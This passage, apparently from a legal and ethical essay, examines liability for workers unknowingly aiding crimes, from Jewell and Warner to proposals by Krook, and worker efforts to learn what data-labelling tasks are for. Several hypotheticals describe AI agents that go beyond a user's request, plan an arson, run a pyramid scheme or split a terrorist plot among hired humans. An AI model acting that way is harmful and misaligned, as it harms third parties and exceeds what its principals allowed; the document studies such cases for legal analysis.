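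### A car from a stranger in Tijuana

As with export controls, a rule that depends on knowledge gives people a reason not to find out. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a leading American case on wilful blindness, a stranger approached two friends in a Tijuana bar. He offered to sell them marijuana, then offered $100 to drive a car across the border. One friend refused and later testified that the offer "didn't sound right to me."

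The other, Charles Jewell, took the job. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the boot, where he noticed an empty space but didn't investigate it. There were 110 pounds of marijuana behind it. According to a drug enforcement agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, but assumed the border officers wouldn't find it because he hadn't.

The appeals court upheld his conviction. The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that drug traffickers would take full advantage of a rule that excused it, because many of their drivers could truthfully say they didn't know what they were carrying.

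Four judges dissented. Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the US Supreme Court, gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico. The child may decide to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he knows that it very probably contains drugs. Kennedy also objected that the jury could have convicted Jewell even if he had believed the car contained no drugs.

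The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, addresses both objections. It requires that the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and deliberately avoided learning the truth. Jurors may not infer knowledge if the defendant actually believed otherwise or was just careless or foolish. A judge may choose to add that someone who failed to investigate out of concern for their safety did not act deliberately, which could help a delivery driver who was afraid to open a suspicious parcel.

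The man who labelled 500 photographs of the same square and chose not to ask about them seems to fit this description of wilful blindness. But labelling photographs for a police force is not normally a crime, so in most countries he could not be convicted for it.

### Twenty thousand tablets under a café counter

Under strict liability, a person can be guilty of an offence without knowing the fact that makes the act illegal. The Law Commission gives the example of a driver whose soft drink somebody has secretly laced with alcohol. If he drives while over the limit, he is guilty of an offence even though he does not know he has drunk alcohol, and the person who laced the drink is guilty too.

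The leading English case on unknowing carriers is the House of Lords' *Warner v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1968). Reginald Warner used to collect scent from a café. The owner told him there was a parcel for him under the counter, and he found two. One contained scent and the other 20,000 amphetamine tablets. Warner said he had assumed both contained scent. He was sentenced to two years in prison after the trial judge told the jury that he was guilty if he had control of the parcel with the tablets, and that his ignorance could only reduce the sentence.

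Most of the Law Lords agreed that the offence of possessing the drugs required no guilty mind, but they thought the trial judge had gone too far. A person who has a parcel might not legally possess its contents if he was completely wrong about what kind of thing it contained and would have refused it had he known. He would lose this protection if he suspected something was wrong, or could have opened the parcel and didn't do so at the first opportunity.

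Warner had the right to open his parcel, and the House of Lords upheld his conviction because a properly instructed jury would have had to convict him. The judges said the position would be different for someone with no right to open the parcel, as is usually true of couriers for delivery apps.

Parliament soon softened the rule. Section 28 of the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 provides a defence for an accused person who did not know of a relevant fact, suspect it, or have reason to suspect it. The last condition makes this less generous to the accused than the test for recklessness, since a person can have reason to suspect something without ever thinking of it.

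### When nobody has a guilty mind

Suppose a shopkeeper asks an AI agent to win him more customers. The agent hires a courier to leave a package at a rival's shop, and the package starts a fire. The courier had no reason to suspect anything, and the shopkeeper expected advertising. The AI planned the fire, but it is not a legal person, so nobody can prosecute it. The innocent agent rule would pass responsibility from the courier to a person with a guilty mind, but no person here had one.

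If the shopkeeper had wanted the fire, he would have acted through both an AI and a blameless person, but using the AI should not protect him from liability. According to *Accomplice Liability*, American law treats a person with the required intent as the main offender whether he acts through a blameless human being or through something that isn't human.

There are also cases in between. The shopkeeper could be reckless if he knew that the agent had already threatened another rival and let it carry on. Or he might have suspected what it was doing and stopped reading its messages, much as Jewell did not check the empty space in the boot. Courts could apply the existing rules in both cases, although a vague instruction and a long unread log would make his state of mind hard to prove.

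The worker may be much easier to find than whoever planned the task. *Operational Agency* (2026) warns that when an AI system causes harm, liability may fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. After a self-driving Uber test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road. A courier hired by an AI agent might have no such duty and no way to stop the plan, but would still be the person recorded by security cameras.

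### Krook's scenarios and proposals

Krook uses three scenarios to show where criminal law might leave nobody responsible. In one, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and is shocked to find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme, with hired people running its meetings. In another, the user hides behind a false identity, so nobody can tell whether the agent followed orders. In the third, several agents divide a crime among themselves and hire people for some of the steps. Krook also considers a user who plainly asks for a crime.

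| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits a crime nobody asked for | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| User cannot be identified | Not liable in practice | Unlikely to be liable | Depends on knowledge |
| Team of agents divides the crime | Depends on intent | Very unlikely to be liable | Depends on knowledge |
| User asks for a crime | Liable | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge or wilful blindness |

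Krook adds a scenario about groups of users, bringing the total to 20 outcomes, and finds that a party is clearly liable in only one of them. This count exaggerates the problem, because five of the outcomes concern the AI agent, which can never be liable under present law, and because a crime can still be punished when some of the people connected with it are innocent. The more serious gap is in the first scenario, where possibly no one is liable.

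In one respect, the gap may be wider than Krook suggests. Krook says a user who intends one crime can be liable for a larger one of the same kind if he foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent.

Krook rejects the idea of prosecuting the AI itself, since a user could open a new chat and have another copy do the same thing. The proposals concern people and companies instead:

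- **Users** would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Krook compares an agent with known criminal tendencies to a dangerous animal, whose keeper has to answer for the harm it does. Knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards could become an offence, though Krook accepts that this might catch legitimate researchers.
- **Developers** would be strictly liable for large-scale public harm, as chemical manufacturers can be for pollution. Courts could also judge a company's state of mind from its policies and practices, so that prosecutors would not need to find one guilty executive.
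- **Workers** would have to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents, for example by making checks before accepting a huge transfer of money. They would also be strictly liable for common-knowledge risks.

The proposals for developers look useful because a company can test its product and change it. Krook concedes that strict liability might be hard to apply, since developers have worked for years on safeguards that people still bypass. The argument for making workers strictly liable is much less developed. The idea appears in the paper's introduction and conclusion, but the section on workers discusses only knowledge and reasonable care.

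### Strict liability for a worker who could not find out

In one of Krook's examples, an AI agent planning a terrorist attack hires different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a sporting event will take place and buy tickets to it. All five jobs are legal. The woman who buys the backpack would find nothing suspicious if she inspected it. If she asked what it was for, the client could tell her it was a birthday present. She may not even know that the client is an AI agent, in which case a well-known risk of working for AI agents would not make her cautious.

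The Privy Council considered a similar problem in *Lim Chin Aik v. Regina* (1962). A minister in Singapore had banned Lim Chin Aik from the territory. There was no evidence that anyone had told him about the order, and the law provided no way for him to find out. A magistrate still convicted him of staying in Singapore, but the Privy Council overturned the conviction on final appeal.

The judges accepted that strict liability can be sensible. A butcher who is liable for bad meat, even if he didn't know it was bad, has a reason to inspect it. But they said the accused must be able to do something that will help people to obey the law, such as supervising, inspecting or improving their own working methods. Otherwise the law would punish someone, in the words quoted in *Lim Chin Aik v The Queen*, "merely in order to find a luckless victim".

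The woman with the backpack fails this test. She could be sure of obeying the law only if she stopped running errands for strangers. Some supporters of strict liability might welcome that, because AI agents would have more trouble recruiting people. But it would also end much harmless work, and people who badly needed the money would probably keep taking the jobs despite the risk.

The proposal might be defensible if "common-knowledge risks" covered only jobs that everybody knows are dangerous, such as passing a stranger's money through one's own bank account, but strict liability would then add little to a duty of reasonable care. A defence like the one in the Misuse of Drugs Act would achieve the same result more fairly, because it would protect the woman with the backpack but not someone who had ignored an obvious warning. The platform and the agent's operator are better candidates for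 strict liability, since they can inspect the whole set of jobs.

### Blame among many hands

A worker can obey the law and still do something wrong, so moral responsibility is a separate question. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is responsible for the result.

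Thompson thought each person should answer for what they had contributed, unless they had acted under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. He rejected the easy answers of blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the organisation as a whole. In his view, failing to foresee a particular mistake does not excuse an official who should have realised that mistakes of that kind were likely. By this standard, the shopkeeper could deserve blame for the fire if he knew that agents like his often broke the law to reach their goals, but the courier would not deserve any.

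A worker might also say that her share was too small to matter. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the destruction. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, nobody on those aircraft would be accountable for the firestorm. Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, whatever difference their own share makes.

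Kutz's principle is a strong reply to a labeller who knows about the police project and says that her boxes are a few hundred among millions. She can take part in the project without supporting it, even if she only wants the wage. But the woman labelling twenty harmless-looking streets intends to finish a batch of labels, not to help track demonstrators, so the principle gives no reason to hold her accountable for the tracking.

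The doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity more as a matter of degree. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they argue that a helper's blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much she contributes to it and how responsible she is for contributing. Her responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily, and whether she knew, or should have known, that she was contributing and that the result was wrong. They multiply these factors, so a helper who had no way of knowing deserves no blame, even if the result is terrible. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds to the blame.

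On this account, the man with 500 photographs deserves some blame because he should have known. He deserves less if he badly needed the money, and less still because his contribution was small. Kutz would be more reluctant to excuse him for contributing little, and he seems right about cases where everyone involved could use that excuse. If a million people each do a millionth of the work, the wrong is no smaller than if one person had done it all.

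### What a blameless worker might still owe

Whether a worker "should have known" depends on what she could be expected to ask beforehand. A reasonable duty to inquire would be stronger when the job might do more harm or the request is more unusual, and weaker when it is harder to ask. A worker hired to leave a sealed canister beside a ventilation shaft ought to find out what is in it or refuse, while one hired to ask a library for its opening hours need not investigate the client.

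The duty also depends on whether asking could reveal anything. If the worker can ask only the client, who may be lying, she has to decide from what she can see, and it would be unfair to blame her for not discovering more.

Blameless people may also owe something afterwards. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Moral Luck*, imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to persuade him that he wasn't to blame, but we would think it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. It may lead him to want to do something for the family, even though it isn't guilt.

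A courier who discovers that she collected an old man's savings for a fraudster can probably help most by sharing what she knows. She may have the client's messages, the drop-off address and a description of the person who took the package. The victim has a good claim to this information, even though he has no good reason to blame her. She risks little by handing it over if the police believe her, but the drivers in Operation Spiderweb say they reported the drones themselves, and they spent more than fifteen months in custody. It would be harsh to call someone a wrongdoer for wanting to see a lawyer before coming forward.

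It is harder to justify asking the courier to repay the victim's loss. If she earned $20 for a delivery that cost the victim $12,000, handing over the $20 would be a decent gesture, since she has no wish to profit from the fraud. But the fraudster owes the $12,000, even if she is easier to find. Now that she knows about the fraud, she can't claim ignorance if the same client offers her another delivery.

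## Efforts to give workers a right to know and to refuse, 2008 to 2026

Since 2008, researchers, campaigners and workers have looked for ways to tell people what a job is for before they start it, and to let them turn it down without losing their income. They have made some progress on pay and working conditions but very little on what the work is used for.

### Disclosure and a way to opt out

In 2008, Zittrain warned about hidden work and proposed that requesters disclose what they were doing, either voluntarily or because the law required it. A person solving a captcha, for example, ought to know whether the answer will help a university library, a political party or a spammer. Zittrain knew of no law that dealt specifically with hidden tasks, but suggested using the bans on unfair or deceptive trade practices that many American states already had. Those bans would probably work better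 against a requester who lied about a task's purpose than against one who didn't mention it.

Zittrain modelled the opt-out on the signals that website owners use to ask search engines not to collect links from a site, or not to count a link as approval of the page it leads to. He wanted people to have similar control over where their mental effort went. But these signals work because search engine companies choose to follow them, and a spammer would have no reason to honour an opt-out. People would also need to be told what a task was for before they could opt out of its purpose.

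Zittrain also wanted workers to be able to contact one another and take their reputations from one task market to another. A worker whose good record counts elsewhere has less to lose by leaving. Ten years later, most of Figure Eight's customers were still anonymous to its workers.

### Workers who rated their requesters

In January 2009, Irani and Six Silberman launched Turkopticon, a website with a browser extension that let Mechanical Turk workers warn each other about requesters. Workers could rate a requester from one to five on pay, speed of payment, fairness and communication, and add a comment. The extension showed the average ratings beside that requester's tasks, so other workers could see them before accepting one.

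Silberman and Irani report in *Operating an employer reputation system* that workers had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters by January 2016. They cite a 2014 experiment in which economists found that effective wages were about 40% higher with well-rated requesters than with the rest. Well-rated requesters also attracted workers nearly twice as fast as badly rated ones.

None of the four ratings covered a task's purpose, but workers could have used the comments to piece it together and warn others. One worker might notice a requester asking for footpaths in a desert, and another might remember that the same requester had asked for border posts the month before. Workers who objected could then hide all of that requester's tasks with a separate add-on, Block Requester. Together these tools provided a crude version of Zittrain's opt-out, as long as the requester kept using a recognised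 name.

Some requesters used other names. LinkedIn had business cards typed up through an intermediary called "Oscar Smith", and a Google speech project posted tasks as "Project Endor". A co-founder of CrowdFlower, an intermediary later renamed Figure Eight, helped collect Turkopticon's first reviews, and CrowdFlower eventually received more low ratings than any other requester. Those ratings could warn workers about poor pay, but they didn't show which customer had ordered a task.

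Only about 1,000 people posted reviews in an average month, or 2% of the site's roughly 50,000 active workers. If only a few workers saw a clue to a task's purpose, there could easily have been no reviewers among them. Some tasks, such as transcribing the two-minute Somali recordings, contained no clue, so even reviews from every transcriber might not have revealed the purpose.

In 2015 Turkopticon's users and designers drafted a new form with a box for marking a task as "deceptive" and a space to explain why. Workers who discovered that a task had a false purpose could have used the form to report it. The form was still a draft when Silberman and Irani described it.

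Some workers who knew enough to object to a requester kept working for it. A 2015 study found that 10% of requesters posted 98% of the tasks. Silberman and Irani write that workers who came to dislike one of these large requesters often felt trapped, because they needed the steady income and would have lost time looking for a replacement.

### Google's employees and Google's crowdworkers

CrowdFlower had left Mechanical Turk by the time its workers labelled drone images for Project Maven in 2017, so Turkopticon's ratings no longer appeared beside its tasks. Protests by Google employees led executives to let the Maven contract lapse. The employees had also petitioned the company to give up "warfare technology", but The Intercept notes that executives did not promise to avoid military work in future.

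Google's employees could learn about their own jobs from news about the company. They could also talk to one another and take their demands to the people who could end the contract. Many of them would probably have been expensive to replace. Even so, they had trouble getting the facts. Executives told them the contract was worth only $9 million, while internal documents showed that Google expected it to grow to $250 million.

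The crowdworkers had none of these advantages. They were contractors in countries as far apart as Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia. To petition anyone, they would have had to write to an unnamed client about a project they could not identify. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that workers should have a right to know what they are working on, and called this "a basic dimension of democracy".

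A later dispute suggests that knowing the client's name is not enough to protect workers. GlobalLogic, a subcontractor, employed people to help train Google's Gemini models. In September 2025 it dismissed almost 250 of them after several had complained about pay differences and asked for better conditions, as Rojas reported in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. The timing does not prove that the complaints led to the dismissals, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. But these workers knew the client was Google and could join a union at its parent company, and they still lost their jobs. Google said that GlobalLogic was responsible for their employment conditions.

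### What Kenya's data labellers have asked for

In August 2024, Kenyan data labellers attended a workshop in Nairobi with content moderators from Essen in Germany. The Germans had won breaks from the screen and special glasses to reduce eye strain. Joan Kinyua, who became president of the Data Labelers Association, says in *Organizing Across Borders* that this encouraged the Kenyans to set up a legally recognised organisation. The association launched in February 2025 with some of its funding from Turkopticon. It had 339 members after a week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and about 800 by that October.

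The association wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to "draconian" non-disclosure agreements, according to Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Looser agreements would let workers compare their tasks, which would help them learn what the tasks are for.

Kinyua wants more than that. "I want to know who I'm working for," she says in *Human Capital* (2026), and she wants to know whether the technology is supposed to help people. She describes a colleague at an organisation called Tech for Animals, which explains what its AI is for and includes him in decisions. She believes publicly naming and shaming technology companies has worked where laws have not. But workers can do this only if they know which company to name, so anonymity also protects clients from bad publicity.

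The Data Labelers Association has drafted a voluntary code of conduct for employers. WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* reports that the association worked with Kenyan ministries and a human rights organisation, and that one labelling company, CloudFactory, was already willing to improve its terms. The code's reported provisions cover contracts, fair pay, breaks, sick and maternity leave, free association and psychological support, but none requires an employer to say what the labels are for.

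That order of priorities may be sensible for people who sometimes don't get paid at all. An employer may not know what the work is for either. Data workers quoted in SUPERRR's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions* want explicit job descriptions and direct contracts with the client, which would at least tell them who the client is.

Kenya's government has also drafted a policy on AI work that would require employers to provide written contracts and grievance procedures and to disclose their pay structures. It would apply to foreign technology companies that use Kenyan outsourcing firms. ITWeb Africa's *Kenya sets standards for AI workers* mentions no duty to disclose the end use of the work.

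### Asking for a contract under European law

Some workers don't have a copy of their own contract. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes how five moderators in Kenya and Nigeria used European data-protection law to request their records from two outsourcing companies, Teleperformance and Sama. The law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. It can apply to workers elsewhere if their data passes through Europe.

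The requests took from November 2024 to March 2025. Four of the five received contracts or an appointment letter, and the two who had worked for Sama also received their non-disclosure agreements. These agreements treated almost anything about the company's operations as confidential and lasted for five years after the worker left.

The contracts explained little about the work. One Teleperformance moderator, whose title was customer representative, said the company told him when it hired him that he would only be translating text. Sama described the job in one document as helping "our community", without using the words "content moderation". A rule that merely requires employers to describe a job will not reveal much about the end use if they can describe it this vaguely to workers.

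The sample of five people shows that the method can work, but it is too small to establish how often companies withhold contracts. The method probably can't reveal a job's purpose, because a labeller's right to data about herself doesn't cover a client's plans for the photographs she labelled.

### Scoring employers

Fairwork gives companies a score out of ten for how they treat workers. Its standards for AI work require employers to warn people about the risks of a job, such as violent material, before they accept it. The contract must identify the employer, and workers must be able to get an explanation of any AI systems involved in their work. None of these standards requires the employer to identify the client or say what the client will do with the results.

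Fairwork's scores have led to some improvements. Appen scored four out of ten in 2025, after it made 15 changes, including dropping the software it used to monitor remote workers. Sama initially met none of the standards. It then made 24 changes and scored five in 2023, but its score fell to three at the next assessment.

The Appen score covers one site in the Philippines with about 1,400 data workers and excludes Appen's large remote workforce. Moderators at the site can ask to move to another project, but Fairwork found that many workers felt they had little real choice about accepting assignments. Fairwork could extend its rule about warnings to cover end use. It encourages companies that buy data work to write its standards into their supplier contracts, and these buyers are more likely than the labelling company to know the end use.

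### A box to exclude weapons and surveillance

After her experience with the border-crossing task, Kauffman proposed in February 2026 letting workers tick a box to exclude themselves from projects that build weapons or surveillance systems. Platforms already ask workers what devices they own, what music they like and where they shop, and use the answers to decide which tasks to show them. She argues that a platform that can hide a task from workers who don't own an iPhone can also hide one from workers who object to it.

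The box is more practical than a right to question every client. The requester would have to tell the platform whether a task was for weapons or surveillance, but the worker would not need to see the client's name. She also would not have to turn down individual tasks, so she could not lose status for refusing too often, as Uber drivers could.

The box would fail if the requester gave a false answer or did not know the answer. The platform would also hold a list of people who object to military work, and might quietly offer them fewer tasks of other kinds. If only a few people ticked the box, the client would still get its labels from everyone else. No large platform appears to have adopted the idea.

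### What European and international law requires

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Leila Chaibi, a French member of the European Parliament who helped pass it, told Rojas that it does not mention click workers. But its definition of a platform includes companies that organise paid work online. Because the directive applies only to work done in the EU, it can protect a labeller in Spain but not one in Nairobi.

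The Directive makes it easier for people to claim that they are really employees. It also makes platforms explain the automated systems they use to monitor workers, hand out tasks or set pay. Platforms must give workers a private way to contact one another, much as Zittrain had wanted, which workers could use to compare tasks. But the Directive doesn't require platforms to tell workers what the client will do with their work.

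The International Labour Organization discussed its own standard at its conferences in 2025 and 2026. During the 2026 conference, Kenyan groups including the Data Labelers Association called on their government to treat all workers with dignity, according to The Standard's *Kenyan platform workers demand protection against exploitation* (2026). The resulting Convention could help labellers outside Europe, but only in countries that ratify it. Like the Directive, it covers how platforms manage and pay people, not what their work is ultimately used for.

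Chaibi thought another European directive, which requires companies to check their supply chains for human-rights abuses, could also help data labellers. Member states have been questioning that law. A company could also obey it by checking how its suppliers treat labellers, without telling the labellers anything.

### Secret clients, unknown buyers and vague answers

Workers rarely need the details that clients may object to disclosing, such as trade secrets or military plans. A general notice such as "border enforcement" would not name the desert or the agency, and the platform could check the client's identity privately and keep it off the task page. If even a general notice would reveal too much, the client could offer the work only to people who had agreed in advance to do secret government work without knowing what each task was for.

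A client that doesn't yet know the end use can say so, and can disclose whether it plans to sell the data to anyone who wants it and whether it already has military customers. The worker then has to decide whether to accept the work without knowing its end use. If the client later finds a new kind of buyer, it can tell workers before they start another batch, though that won't help those who object to how the labels they have already made will be used.

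A requirement to state the purpose could produce many notices that read "to improve AI". Fixed questions would be harder to dodge. A platform could ask whether the customer is an armed force, a police force or an immigration authority, or sells to one, and accept only "yes", "no" or "not known". It could close the accounts of requesters who lied. Such questions might have helped Fatma, whose manager in Sofia gave a true but incomplete answer about the client.

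The questions would still miss some uses that workers object to, and a platform would need staff to check the answers. But the questions would add little to the cost of a task, because a worker could read three short answers once and then label hundreds of pictures.

### Workers who cannot afford to refuse

Disclosure may change nothing for people who badly need the money, as Goldman objected to Zittrain. It could even make a worker's position worse. She may feel guilty about work she can't afford to leave, and if the work turns out to be part of a crime, she can no longer say she didn't know.

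Platforms and employers could make it easier for workers to refuse a task by paying them for time already spent, offering them other work and not counting the refusal against them. The client should pay for this, because it would otherwise save money by choosing workers with no alternative.

Even without these protections, some people who need money refuse. Kauffman had no other job when she gave up GeoHIVE's tasks. A worker who stays can use the information to ask for higher pay, raise the matter with a union or look for a different job. She may also decide she has no objection to the work.
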